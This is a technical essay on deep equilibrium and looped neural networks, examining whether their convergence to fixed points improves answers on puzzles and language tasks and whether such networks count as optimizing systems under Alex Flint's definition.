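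Even without this complication, we could infer little about a model's layers from the fixed point of the whole model. The three-layer example turns x into 6x + 3, so its only fixed point is −0.6. If each output is fed back in as the next input, a starting value of 1 gives 9, then 57, and the values keep moving away from −0.6. The network's ordinary output for an input of 1 is still 9. Similarly, a language model could converge after 300 passes without its state settling during the single pass it makes in normal use.

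### Shallow networks that match equilibrium models

The comparison between feedforward networks and DEQs can also run in the other direction, from a given DEQ to a feedforward network that behaves like it. Ling, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Equilibrium Models are Almost Equivalent to Not-so-deep Explicit Models*, proved a result of this kind for very wide networks with random weights. Their DEQ has the update map

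f(z; x) = φ(aAz + bBx)/√m

where m is the number of components in the state, A and B are random matrices, a and b set their scale, and φ is the nonlinear function. They keep a small enough that the map is almost certainly a contraction, so each input has one fixed point.

"Almost equivalent" refers to two tables, called kernels, with one number for each pair of inputs. In the conjugate kernel, the number is the average inner product of the final states for the two inputs, which measures how similarly the network represents them. In the neural tangent kernel, it measures how much a small training step on one input would change the output for the other. When a network is wide enough and its training steps are small, the neural tangent kernel barely changes during training and largely determines what the network learns.

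Ling and colleagues assumed that the data come from a Gaussian mixture, in which each class is normally distributed around its own mean, and that the number of examples n and the number of dimensions are both large and of comparable size. Under these conditions, the DEQ's conjugate kernel is close to a much simpler matrix, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This matrix depends on φ, a and b only through four numbers. Feedforward networks have kernels of the same form, so one can choose a shallow network's nonlinear functions to give the same four numbers. The two kernels then have nearly the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Ling and colleagues proved a similar result for the neural tangent kernel.

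In experiments, feedforward networks designed this way performed about as well as the corresponding DEQs on Gaussian mixtures and three standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10. This suggests that the DEQ's extra computation brings little benefit for some tasks. However, the theory doesn't cover trained transformers, and two networks with matching kernels can still give different outputs for the same input.

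The result also does not imply that the shallow network's layers approach a fixed point, since a network can match a DEQ's output without doing so. For example, the scalar DEQ with the map 0.5z + x outputs 2x, and a single layer that doubles its input gives exactly the same output.

Some researchers train networks to take such shortcuts. Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models*, recorded the states that Anderson acceleration passed through as it approached a DEQ's fixed point. They then trained a second network to map any of those states directly to the fixed point. With the same small number of steps, the second network was 2 to 20 times as accurate as an ordinary DEQ.

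The second network approximates a fixed point because it was trained to. Anyone can check how closely by applying the original DEQ's update map to its output and measuring the fixed-point residual. An ordinary feedforward network has no such map, so anyone who claims that its output is nearly a fixed point has to specify a map before the claim can be tested.

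## Does running to convergence give better answers?

The answers to some problems are naturally fixed points. A standard shortest-route algorithm gives every town a provisional distance from the start, then repeatedly replaces it with the shortest distance through a neighbouring town. Suppose a road of length 1 joins A to B and a road of length 2 joins B to C. If A is the start, the distances to A, B and C go from (0, ∞, ∞) to (0, 1, ∞) to (0, 1, 3). Another pass changes nothing, because these are already the shortest distances.

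In *The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner*, Georgiev, Liò and Buffelli (2024) trained DEQs to find an algorithm's final state without imitating its steps. They trained on problems with 8 to 16 elements and tested on problems with 64. In sorting, the DEQ linked 85% of elements to the right predecessor, compared with 63% for a recurrent network built from the same components. It was also faster. On two shortest-path problems, the two designs scored about the same. Each result is an average of three training runs, and the sorting scores varied a lot between runs.

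A finished answer may be a fixed point of the right algorithm, but a learned map can have other fixed points that are wrong. A network can also give the right answer while its state is still changing, because the output usually keeps only part of the information in the state. Suppose the output is the sign of the state, and the right answer is positive. Under the map tanh(2z), runs that start positive converge to the right answer and runs that start negative converge to the wrong one, with equally small fixed-point residuals. Under the map 2 − z, a run from 0.8 alternates forever between 0.8 and 1.2, and both states give the right answer.

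### Attractor Models

Most looped language models settle approximately, and Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad took this as a reason to solve for the endpoint directly. Their Attractor Model has two parts. The backbone, an ordinary transformer, proposes an output embedding for each position in the text. This is the vector that the model compares with the vector for each token in its vocabulary to predict the next one. A smaller attractor module then refines the proposal y₀:

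yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ; y₀)

The proposal is both the starting state and an input to every pass. The solver uses Anderson acceleration to search for the fixed point and stops when the residual is small relative to the state. Training uses the one-step gradient. Every intermediate state is an output embedding, so one can decode it into a prediction and see what further passes add.

The table compares models trained on educational web text. Lambada tests how well a model predicts words that depend on a passage's wider context, and Core combines the results of several benchmarks.

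| Model | Validation perplexity | Lambada perplexity | Core score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 770M parameters | 13.08 | 22.37 | 22.4 |
| Parcae, 770M | 12.49 | 19.71 | 25.1 |
| Attractor Model, 770M | 12.09 | 15.21 | 26.8 |
| Transformer, 1.3B, twice as many training tokens | 11.95 | 17.26 | 25.5 |

The Attractor Model beat the larger transformer on Lambada and Core but did slightly worse on validation perplexity. It also beat both alternatives of its own size on all three measures, and smaller Attractor Models with 140 million and 370 million parameters did the same at their sizes. Training an Attractor Model took 25–31% less computation than training Parcae.

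In ablations with 60 million parameters, perplexity improved whenever more tokens converged within the step limit.

| Variant | Tokens that converged | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal used only as the starting state | 12.4% | 51.9 |
| Solver starts from zero | 71.3% | 43.9 |
| Solver starts from random noise | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Proposal concatenated with the state | 88.6% | 36.8 |
| Proposal added to the state (the standard design) | 99.7% | 34.1 |

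An ordinary DEQ of the same size had a perplexity of 42.2. This pattern doesn't prove that convergence caused the improvement, because each variant also changes what the module receives or where it starts. The first variant, for example, has no input injection.

The puzzle experiments come closer to isolating the effect of convergence. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad replaced the Tiny Recursive Model's set number of inner updates with a solver. This version has no backbone. Each solve starts from the previous solve's result, and the gradient covers more than one step. They trained the models on about 1,000 examples of either Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard 9 × 9 puzzles, or Maze-Hard, where the task is to find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze.

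| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27M | 0% | 0% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27M | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7M | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 27M | 0% | 0% |
| Attractor Model | 7M | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Attractor Model | 27M | 91.4% | 93.1% |

The Tiny Recursive Model in this table uses attention, unlike the version that solved 87.4% of the Sudokus in Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments. Three language models from early 2025, including DeepSeek R1, scored zero on both tasks.

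With 7 million parameters, solving for the fixed point made the results much worse. With 27 million it made them much better, but only because the Tiny Recursive Model's score fell to exactly zero. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad suggest that solving for a fixed point regularizes larger networks. But a score of zero looks like a training failure, so the comparison at 27 million parameters may reflect stability during training more than the quality of converged answers.

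Other groups have had mixed success in reproducing these results. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, reached only 71.4% on Sudoku-Extreme with 27 million parameters. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, trained their own Attractor Models and reached 94.8% on a subset of the Sudokus but 53.6% on Maze-Hard. The maze score rose to 80.7% when a program that checks answers against the rules chose among the model's candidates, so in roughly a quarter of the mazes the model seems to have found a valid answer but returned a different one.

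### Equilibrium internalization

With an Attractor Model, researchers can test whether the output of the feedforward backbone is nearly a fixed point of the map supplied by the attractor module.

After training, the attractor module barely changes the backbone's proposal. At all three sizes, the language models performed best after a single pass of the module, and decoding the proposal without any passes was nearly as good. Parcae needed about eight passes to reach its best results, and at 140 million parameters, the Attractor Model with no passes matched or beat Parcae with eight. During training, the Attractor Model's solver soon needed only the minimum number of iterations, whereas a DEQ's solver needed more and more.

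Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization. They say it happens because the gradient at the fixed point also trains the backbone, so the fixed point acts as a moving target for the proposal.

The loss doesn't require this outcome, however. Suppose the module's map is 0.5y + ay₀, where y₀ is the proposal, and the correct output is 2. The fixed point is 2ay₀. With a = 0.5 and y₀ = 2, the proposal is already the fixed point. With a = 0.25 and y₀ = 4, the fixed point is still 2 and the loss is the same, but the proposal is off by 2. Something else in the architecture or the training must favour solutions like the first, and it isn't yet clear what.

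For these language models, running to convergence adds almost nothing after training, so any benefit must come from its effect on training. Training the same two modules with exactly one pass throughout would test whether convergence matters during training.

Lin and colleagues' consistency DEQs also skip most of the solver's work, but they are explicitly trained to do so. They learn to predict the fixed point and to make similar predictions from neighbouring states on the solver's path. Without the first objective, one-step predictions are inaccurate, and without the second, the network predicts well in one step but less reliably over several. The loss also includes a small term for answering the task correctly.

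| Evaluations of the network | WikiText-103 perplexity: DEQ | Consistency DEQ | ImageNet accuracy: multiscale DEQ | Consistency DEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255.9 | 47.9 | 1.4% | 47.1% |
| 2 | 223.4 | 39.0 | 9.7% | 58.3% |
| 8 | 104.3 | 26.4 | 71.3% | 74.0% |

An ordinary DEQ depends on convergence, since its perplexity falls from 104 after 8 evaluations to about 24 after 30. This shows that a model trained at its fixed points gives poor answers far from them, but not that it is better than a model trained to answer after a set number of passes.

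The consistency DEQ still performs much worse when it takes only one step, while an Attractor Model performs only slightly worse when it takes no steps. One likely reason is that a single step of the consistency DEQ runs little more than one block, whereas the Attractor Model's proposal comes from a full transformer.

### Settled and wrong

In January 2026, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* examined how the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's state moves as it works on hard Sudokus. The error averaged over many puzzles falls smoothly with each pass, but on a single puzzle it usually stays flat for many passes and then drops to zero almost at once. Some runs reach the right answer early, while others stay near a wrong answer before jumping to the right one. Some failed runs wander or oscillate, and others settle at a fixed point that decodes to a wrong grid.

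In one puzzle, the researchers found a right and a wrong fixed point that both attracted nearby states. Runs that started closer to the right one reached it in one or two passes. Runs that started closer to the wrong one stayed there for many passes or never left. The researchers also counted repeated digits within rows, columns and boxes. On the straight line from the wrong fixed point to the right one, the count rose slightly before falling to zero, so the wrong answer was a shallow local minimum of this count. They considered it premature to conclude that the model runs an optimization algorithm on the count.

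They describe the model as guessing, because it settles on the first fixed point it reaches. If that is right, more guesses should help. One way to get them is to relabel the digits (for example, by swapping all the 3s and 7s), solve the new puzzle and change the labels back. The puzzle is logically the same, but the network treats the digits as unrelated symbols and can follow a different path. Another way is to use ten versions of the network saved during one training run. In both cases, a vote among the runs that halt decides the answer.

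| Remedy | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Adding easier puzzles to the training data | 59.9% |
| Vote over saved versions | 64.2% |
| Vote over relabelled puzzles | 73.2% |
| Both votes | 85.4% |
| All three remedies | 96.9% |

These gains are good evidence that the model can solve many of the puzzles it fails, and that whether it does depends on the path its state takes. They are weaker evidence that the model guesses rather than reasons. Voting would also help a method that makes steady progress but sometimes gets stuck, and the error in the answer could stay flat while the state makes progress that doesn't show in the output. The plots of the state are evidence against such hidden progress, since the state lingers near one point, but they show only two of its many dimensions.

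Wrong fixed points can be very hard to leave. Shi and colleagues added random noise to the final states of failed Tiny Recursive Model runs on Sudoku, and none of the runs recovered, whatever the amount of noise. Adding noise to a fresh starting state worked better. In another test, noise became much less effective after only two passes, long before the model had finished.

They had more success changing the input. They filled in a blank cell with a guess and restarted the model from its usual starting state. At one wrong near-fixed point, the guess raised the relative residual from about 0.0000002 to 0.225, and the new run reached the right answer. Similarly, the stable negative fixed point of the map tanh(2z + x) merges with the unstable one and disappears when x rises to about 0.53. Shi and colleagues verified mergers of this kind with computer-assisted proofs for networks trained on 4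 × 4 Sudokus.

Searching over guesses and relabelled puzzles raised the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 86.0% to 99.7%, without a program to check the answers. Running the model for longer was enough alone to raise it to 98.1%. But on Maze-Hard, longer runs lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 85.1%. Even when a checker could pick any valid answer that appeared during the longer runs, accuracy was no higher than the original 91.6%. With the extra passes, the model found almost no new solutions to the mazes and had more chances to return a wrong answer.

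A model can be guaranteed to have a fixed point and still have wrong ones. In September 2026, *Reasoning on the Simplex* introduced a model whose state is the answer itself. For each cell of a Sudoku, the state holds a probability for every digit, along with some extra numbers for intermediate work. Each update ends with a softmax and resets the given digits, so the state always consists of valid probabilities. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point, because it applies to every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself. In one dimension, a continuous map from the interval between 0 and 1 into itself has an output of at least 0 at the left end and at most 1 at the right end, so the output must equal the input somewhere on the interval.

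The theorem doesn't determine how many fixed points there are or whether iteration reaches one. It also applies to a network with random weights, whose fixed points have nothing to do with the puzzle. After training, the model solved 95.1% of 422,786 Sudokus from Sudoku-Extreme, but on a few puzzles in a held-out set it settled on a stable, incorrect grid. Because the state is a grid, a program can detect such failures by checking it against the rules. The researchers suggest restarting the model when the check fails.

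### Right but unsettled

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has the opposite problem on very easy puzzles. Researchers tested it on completed grids with one row, or only one cell, blanked out, and it remained stable on only about 75% of them. It often found the answer within a few passes and then overwrote it. Sometimes it failed on every pass with a single cell missing, because nothing in the architecture stops it from changing the digits it was given.

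On hard puzzles like those in its training data, the model kept its correct answers. The researchers think that it was trained too little on nearly finished grids, because every training puzzle was hard and the one-step gradient trained each pass separately. Adding a copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in eliminated both the failures on easy puzzles and the drift away from correct answers. It also raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%, so instability explained only a small part of the model's errors there.

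Movahedi and colleagues built a looped transformer that uses convergence as its stopping rule, halting when a pass would change the state by less than 10%. To keep the state from circling a fixed point forever, the model uses damped iteration and shrinks the step size η whenever the residual stops improving for several passes. Near a fixed point, a small enough η makes the iteration converge if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a real part below 1. The map 2z + 1 fails this condition, and its slope after damping is 1 + η, which is still above 1.

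The model has 7 million parameters and solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme and 87.0% of Maze-Hard. It used more passes for Sudokus with more empty cells. However, *Reasoning on the Simplex* reports that the released Sudoku model halts before it reaches a fixed point. It solved 89% of the 1,000 puzzles tested, but its halted states had a median relative residual of 0.031, and none was below 0.001. After 8,000 passes with the stopping rule turned off, a rough test showed that the map still stretched small disturbances in at least one direction in 75% of 128 puzzles.

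The answers can still be right because the output keeps only the highest-scoring digit in each cell. If the digit 7 has a score of 5 and the next-best digit has a score of 1, the scores can keep changing by 0.1 without affecting the answer. A 10% threshold can therefore be a useful stopping rule, even though meeting it doesn't show that the network has reached a fixed point.

A similar residual doesn't imply similar accuracy either. Movahedi and colleagues trained two versions of their model that differ in where they normalize the state. The two had similar median residuals, but one kept improving for almost twice as many passes and reached a higher accuracy.

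### Settled and right

Training can make convergence a better sign of correctness. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) modified the training of a network like the Tiny Recursive Model by starting each run from a random state and adding a little noise at every pass. They tested the network on Sudoku-Extreme and on mazes with only one shortest path.

| Training and use | Sudoku | Maze |
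|---|---|---|
| Original training, 16 passes | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Random starts and noise in training, 16 passes | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| The same, 64 passes | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| The same, 64 passes from each of 128 starting states | 99.8% | 93.0% |

Without the changes to training, choosing the run with the smallest residual could be less accurate than taking a majority vote across several runs, because some runs had converged to wrong answers. With the changes, this method was about as accurate as voting, or more accurate. Huang, Geng and Kolter therefore treat convergence as a learned proxy for correctness, which is reliable only after suitable training.

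Whether more computation should help depends on the network's fixed points and their basins. Extra passes help a run that is already in the basin of a right answer. If right and wrong fixed points both exist, new starting states help more, since some of them may lie in the basin of a right one. If every reachable fixed point is wrong, neither extra passes nor new starting states will help.

Much of the advantage over feedforward networks comes from repeating the same blocks rather than from convergence. A feedforward network with 42 separate blocks solved 2.6% of the Sudokus, although it fitted 94% of its training data. A network of the same depth that repeated two blocks 21 times solved 32.6%.

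*Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that could converge to wrong answers after conventional training. The model takes its own previous prediction as an input. In conventional training, that prediction comes from a single pass, but in use it comes from a long series of passes. As the trained model ran longer, its predictions changed less from one pass to the next and became more confident, but their error grew. Training on predictions from the model's own longer runs raised its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 32.6% to 99.2%, and further passes then lowered the error.

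The language version of the model in *Reasoning on the Simplex* also depends on how training used its passes. It has 201 million parameters, and training ran 16 passes without recording them, then computed the gradient from the passes that followed. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, the model scored 32.0% after one pass, 28.4% after eight, 49.5% after 16 and 51.9% after 24. The drop between one pass and eight suggests that each pass did not steadily refine the answer. The predictions became useful at about the depth where training had begun computing the gradient.

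## Is a network that converges an optimizing system?

Convergence may be enough to make a network an optimizing system, even if the network's answer is wrong. Alex Flint (2020) proposed the term in *The ground of optimization*. An optimizing system tends to move from any configuration in a large set, its basin of attraction, towards a smaller target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. The target set is wherever the system reliably ends up, whether or not anyone wanted that result.

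Flint applies the definition to whole physical systems and doesn't look for a part that does the optimizing. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, and so does a tree, which grows to full size even if someone cuts off a branch. Moving billiard balls don't qualify, because shifting one changes where they come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, since it stays in its new orbit after a push. A capped bottle of water also doesn't qualify, because it keeps its water in but doesn't recapture a molecule that is already outside.

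### The square-root program

Flint's main computational example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (z² − 2)². It starts from z = 1 and repeats

z ← z − 0.001 × 4z(z² − 2)

until the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁸. If someone overwrites z with another number while the program is running, the next step starts from the new number, and the program still ends near 1.414. Most software isn't like this. Overwriting a variable in a busy web server would probably crash it or produce a wrong answer.

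The program repeatedly applies an update map to find a fixed point. A DEQ's solver also finds a fixed point, and the program has some of the same difficulties. The result depends on the first guess, although Flint writes that this can be any number, because the map has three fixed points, at √2, −√2 and 0. Starts between 0.1 and 15 lead to √2, but starting at −1 leads to −√2, and starting at 0 ends the run immediately because the gradient there is zero. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step overshoots so far that the estimate grows without limit.

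The program stops about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ from √2, on whichever side it approached from, so the last digits also depend on the direction of approach. The target set is therefore a tiny interval, and the basin is a limited range of numbers. The program still meets the definition of an optimizing system because the basin is far larger than the target set.

### A face recognizer built in two ways

According to Flint, a system that identifies faces by running a feedforward network is an AI system but not an optimizing system. This is probably because it doesn't recover from disturbances. For example, if a network's three layers add 1, double, and add 3, an input of 1 gives 2, 4 and then 7. If someone overwrites the 4 with 10 before the last layer runs, the output is 13 instead of 7, and nothing later corrects it.

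The feedforward recognizer might qualify as an optimizing system if it didn't have to withstand disturbances. It ends in the same state whatever numbers were in its working memory beforehand, because each layer writes over them, so it has many possible starting configurations and a small set of final ones. But it has no way to recover from changes made halfway through. The ability to recover is a matter of degree, though, since some language models partly return to their usual path after researchers displace the state at a middle layer.

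Now suppose engineers build the recognizer as a DEQ. Its first layers turn a photograph into an input x, a solver finds the fixed point z* of f(z; x), and a last layer turns z* into a name. Suppose also that f is a contraction and that the solver just applies f repeatedly until the fixed-point residual is tiny.

| Part of the definition | Square-root program | DEQ face recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | Physical states of the computer | Physical states of the computer |
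| Basin of attraction | The program is running and the estimate is in the right range | The solver is running, the input and weights are intact, and z has any value |
| Target set | The estimate is very close to √2 | z is very close to z* |
| Disturbances it corrects | Changes to the estimate | Changes to z |

The configurations are physical states because Flint wants to analyse the complete system, not an inert part that something outside it is optimizing. With these choices, the DEQ recognizer is literally an optimizing system and the feedforward recognizer isn't, even if both give the same name to every photograph.

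### Disturbing different parts

The DEQ recognizer corrects changes to its state, but other changes can move the target or eliminate it. In the scalar example 0.5z + x with x = 1, plain iteration normally converges to 2.

| Change made during the run | Where plain iteration ends |
|---|---|
| State overwritten with 10 | 2 |
| x raised to 3 for a few passes, then returned to 1 | 2 |
| x raised to 3 permanently | 6 |
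| Weight raised from 0.5 to 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Weight raised from 0.5 to 1.2, with the state above 0 | Grows without limit |

Flint measures the robustness of an optimizing system by how many of its dimensions one can disturb, and by how much. If a DEQ's layer is a contraction and its state has 75,000 components, one can change all of them at once, by any amount that the number format can hold, and the iteration will still converge to the same fixed point. The network is not very robust to changes in its weights, because the solver does not restore them. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one bit of a weight can change it from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

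Solvers other than plain iteration have a memory, which a disturbance can also corrupt. Broyden's method estimates the slope of g(z) = f(z; x) − z from its last step. In the example, it starts at z = 0, where g is 1, and moves to z = 1. Suppose someone changes z to 10 before the solver evaluates g again. The solver has recorded a step of 1, but g has fallen from 1 to −4, so it estimates a slope of −5 instead of −0.5. Its next step therefore only reaches 9.2, but that step gives it the correct slope, and the following step reaches the fixed point, 2.

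The solver corrected its stored slope estimate here because in one dimension a single step reveals the whole slope. In many dimensions, each step corrects the estimate in only one direction, and a bad estimate could send the state out of the basin before it is fully corrected. Some damage is permanent even in one dimension. For example, setting the solver's matrix B to zero makes every later step zero, so the state never moves again.

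A second measure, duality, is how cleanly one can separate the object being optimized from the engine doing the optimizing. A robot that moves a vase has high duality, while a tree has none, because no part of it directs the growth of the rest. The DEQ recognizer resembles the robot. Its state is the object, and its weights, solver and processor are the engine. In both systems, the object can absorb large disturbances, but a tiny disturbance to the engine can disable it.

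### Is the input a target?

The third measure, retargetability, is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target without making it less robust. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no such change will redirect a ball in a valley.

By this measure, a DEQ is highly retargetable through its input. With the map 0.5z + x, setting x to half of any number makes that number the new target. The face recognizer is harder to retarget, because making it settle on a state that decodes to a particular name requires a photograph that the network identifies as that person.

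One could also say that changing x leaves the target set unchanged. Suppose the set contains every pair (x, z) with z = 2x. If x changes from 1 to 3 while z is 2, the pair leaves the set, and the solver returns it to the set by changing z to 6. Under this description, the system is robust to changes in its input, and those changes don't retarget it. The definition allows both descriptions, so a claim about a DEQ's robustness or retargetability has to specify the target set.

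A commenter on Flint's essay found the same flexibility in the satellite example. Atmospheric drag is a disturbance if the target is a particular orbit, but if the target is wreckage on the ground, drag is part of the optimizing system and the rockets that correct the orbit are the disturbance.

The robot's stored goal also differs from the recognizer's input because it specifies where a vase should be, and the robot changes the room to match. The input describes a photograph, and the solver changes only numbers in the computer's memory. If a DEQ controls a robot, the robot and its surroundings may form a larger optimizing system, but that doesn't depend on the DEQ's convergence. A feedforward controller that steers a robot back on course after each push would also be part of an optimizing system, although none of its passes is one.

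### Several fixed points

An update map with more than one stable fixed point can be an optimizing system, because Flint allows a target set with several members. A ball in a valley with several low points, for example, may come to rest in any of them. Under the map tanh(2z), overwriting a state of 0.9 with −0.1 changes the final state from 0.96 to −0.96. The system still reaches its target set, which contains both values, but a recognition network disturbed in this way might output a different label.

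If the target set contains only correct answers, a network that converges is an optimizing system only when it starts in the basin of a correct answer. Runs that settle on wrong answers can be just as robust to noise. When Shi and colleagues added noise to the final states of failed Sudoku runs, none of the runs recovered. Under the definition, this resistance to noise counts in favour of calling those runs optimization, even though they led to wrong grids.

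Having many fixed points can also make the target set too large. Under the map f(z) = z, every state is a fixed point, so the residual is always zero and no state moves. The target set is then no smaller than the basin, as with the capped bottle.

A network that ends in a repeating cycle can also be an optimizing system. Flint treats a limit cycle, a loop that attracts nearby states, as a target set with several members. His example, a satellite in orbit, is a mistake by his own account, because a satellite doesn't return to its orbit after a push. Some of the maze networks that Anil and colleagues tested are better candidates, because they ended in the same cycle from different starting states.

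### Limits on the number of passes

Solvers usually have a step limit, and a disturbance near the end of a run may come too late to correct. Suppose the solver for 0.5z + 1 always makes ten passes. If someone sets the state to 10 after the second pass, the output is 2.03, but if they do so after the ninth, it is 6.

A solver that stops only when the residual is small doesn't have this problem, because the disturbance raises the residual and the solver keeps going. But it doesn't correct changes made after it stops, and neither does the square-root program after it leaves its loop.

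Flint discusses a similar limit for physical systems, all of which eventually run out of power and decay. He suggests, as one option, specifying a time T and calling something an optimizing system if it tends towards its target set until T. For a DEQ with a step limit, one would also have to specify how late a disturbance can come. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, likewise suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a system's path.

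### Loops that drift

A loop that never settles is generally not an optimizing system. Under the map z + 1, adding 7 to the state leaves it 7 higher on every later pass, much as a satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. Of the looped language models that Blayney and colleagues measured, Ouro drifts most clearly, so its state has no evident target set.

A system that recovers from disturbances is not an optimizing system unless it also has a fixed target. For example, the map that takes z to 0.5z + t on pass t corrects disturbances, but it returns the state to a path that rises forever.

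A state that keeps drifting can also have a feature that converges, such as its direction. If each pass adds 1 to the first of two components, the direction approaches that of (1, 0), even if someone changes either component by a finite amount along the way. Flint allows a system to be robust along some dimensions and not others, so the direction could count as the quantity that reaches a target. Whether the network counts as an optimizing system then depends on which features of the state we choose to track.

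### Attractors, agents and learning

A review posted under Flint's essay points out that the definition isn't especially new, because dynamical systems theory already calls this kind of target set an attractor. Flint makes the same connection. The reviewer adds that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since a disturbance that doesn't push the system out of its basin of attraction only gives it a new starting point.

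The clause requires the basin to include disturbed configurations from the middle of a run, as well as those from which a run normally begins. The reviewer is right that this adds nothing for plain iteration on a DEQ. The next pass depends only on the current state, the input and the weights, so overwriting the state is the same as starting again from another one. But the clause matters for the feedforward recognizer, which would count as an optimizing system if its basin contained only normal starting configurations.

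The reviewer mainly objects that the definition leaves out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argues that if we ignore learning and worry about optimizing systems in general, we have to group AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which require very different solutions.

The DEQ recognizer supports this complaint. It handles many photographs, but it receives the current one as input, and its weights, which it learned in training, don't change while the solver runs. Calling the recognizer an optimizing system therefore doesn't imply that it can adapt to an unfamiliar environment.

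Flint's essay treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within optimizing systems. In the discussion below the essay, he agreed that a black hole pulling in surrounding matter is an optimizing system under his definition, and that the definition is not yet a good account of agency.

The reviewer also asked for an example of an AI system that optimizes but isn't an agent, because the essay's example of a non-agent was a tree. The DEQ recognizer is such a system, but it only partly answers the complaint, because the reviewer was mainly concerned with systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

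### Optimization without steps

Another commenter objected that the definition requires time. A program could minimize a convex function by differentiating it and solving algebraically for the point where the gradient is zero. Most people would call this optimization, but the program has no estimate that improves over time. Flint asked whether the problem was only that you can't identify an optimizing system from a single moment. The commenter replied that a problem such as "maximize f(x)" is stated without reference to time, so it would be surprising if solving it had to involve time.

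The objection applies directly to DEQs, because their definition doesn't specify how to find the fixed point. If the update map is linear, f(z; x) = Wz + Ux, the fixed point satisfies

(I − W)z* = Ux

When a DEQ's fixed-point equation is linear, standard elimination can solve it in a preset number of operations by removing one unknown after another. If someone changes an intermediate number, the error generally carries through to the answer. Plain iteration, when it converges, finds the same fixed point and corrects such changes to the state. The same DEQ can therefore be an optimizing system when solved by iteration but not when solved by elimination.

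The choice of iterative solver can determine whether the system returns to a fixed point after a disturbance. Plain iteration on 2z + 1 moves away from the fixed point at −1 unless it starts there, so its basin contains only that point. Broyden's method can reach −1 from other starting states. After a disturbance, its first step usually misses because its slope estimate is wrong, but that step corrects the estimate and the next one reaches −1.

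A third commenter suggested using "maximizer" for anything that finds the highest value of an objective, and "optimizer" for a process that improves a state step by step. Flint's term is closer to the second, although a system can approach its target without improving anything people care about. Given this distinction, the objection is more about the word "optimizing" than about the behaviour Flint singled out. The objection still shows that not meeting his definition isn't evidence that a network has no objective.

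### How small is a small target?

The definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin, but it doesn't include a way to measure either. One commenter asked whether a target set with one state fewer than the whole space would be enough. In the discussion, Flint suggested comparing the sizes of the target set and the basin. A system whose target set and basin are equally large would then have no optimization.

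This comparison gives odd results for networks. If z is a single 16-bit number, it has at most 2¹⁶ possible values, so going from any of them to one target value narrows the possibilities by up to 16 bits. For a state with 75,000 such components, the figure is up to 1.2 million bits. But a program that repeatedly sets the same components to zero would get the same score.

A commenter raised this problem using the example of a program that keeps resetting a variable to zero, and noted that adding dummy variables can make the basin arbitrarily large. The map f(z) = 0 is the strongest possible contraction and corrects any change to the state in one pass. The ratio therefore measures how much information about the starting state a process erases, rather than how hard its target is to find.

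Several commenters proposed replacing the target set with a ranking of states, so that a system counts as optimizing if it keeps moving to higher-ranked states. Flint worried that some ranking would fit almost any system. DEQs give this worry some support, because every contraction moves steadily up a ranking of states by closeness to its fixed point. Flint was open to using a ranking if someone could also measure how tightly it constrains the system, but he wanted to keep the requirement that the system recover from disturbances.

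### Simple attractors

Many optimizing systems are dull. For example, a metal bar with one hot end reaches an even temperature from a huge range of starting temperatures. *Defining optimization* discusses such cases as "boring optimization". A simple attractor lacks the surprising or impressive quality that usually interests people in optimization.

Dovetail accepts that attractors count as optimizing systems, but looks for the more interesting cases among agents. It also notes that researchers have no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and that the danger from powerful AI comes from its ability to optimize its environment. This is a reason to call a convergent DEQ an optimizing system without implying that it is dangerous. Iterating the scalar map 0.5z + x only doubles x, yet the map qualifies as fully as a large face recognizer does.

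A stricter definition could exclude the scalar map by requiring a difficult target or a complicated path to it. But that definition would need a measure of difficulty, and a network's convergence doesn't provide one. The recognizer's task is hard because faces are hard to tell apart, which is equally true when a feedforward network does the task.

### The same function from different processes

Whether something is an optimizing system depends on how it computes its answer, not on which answer it gives. Repeatedly replacing z with 0.5z + x converges to 2x, the same result as multiplying x by 2, but only the iteration corrects a change to its state along the way. If z is changed partway through, it still converges to 2x.

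Even a feedforward face recognizer would qualify as an optimizing system if someone ran it in a loop on the same photograph. Overwriting an activation would affect the current run, but the next run would recompute every layer from the photograph, using the same weights, and return the original answer. Updating all the layers in parallel sweeps would also remove the disturbance within a single evaluation, if enough sweeps followed it.

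A network can also stop being an optimizing system while giving almost the same answers. Because of equilibrium internalization, a trained Attractor Model's feedforward backbone predicts nearly as well without the solver. But the model needs the solver to correct a change to the state, which it can do at least if the state stays in the same basin.

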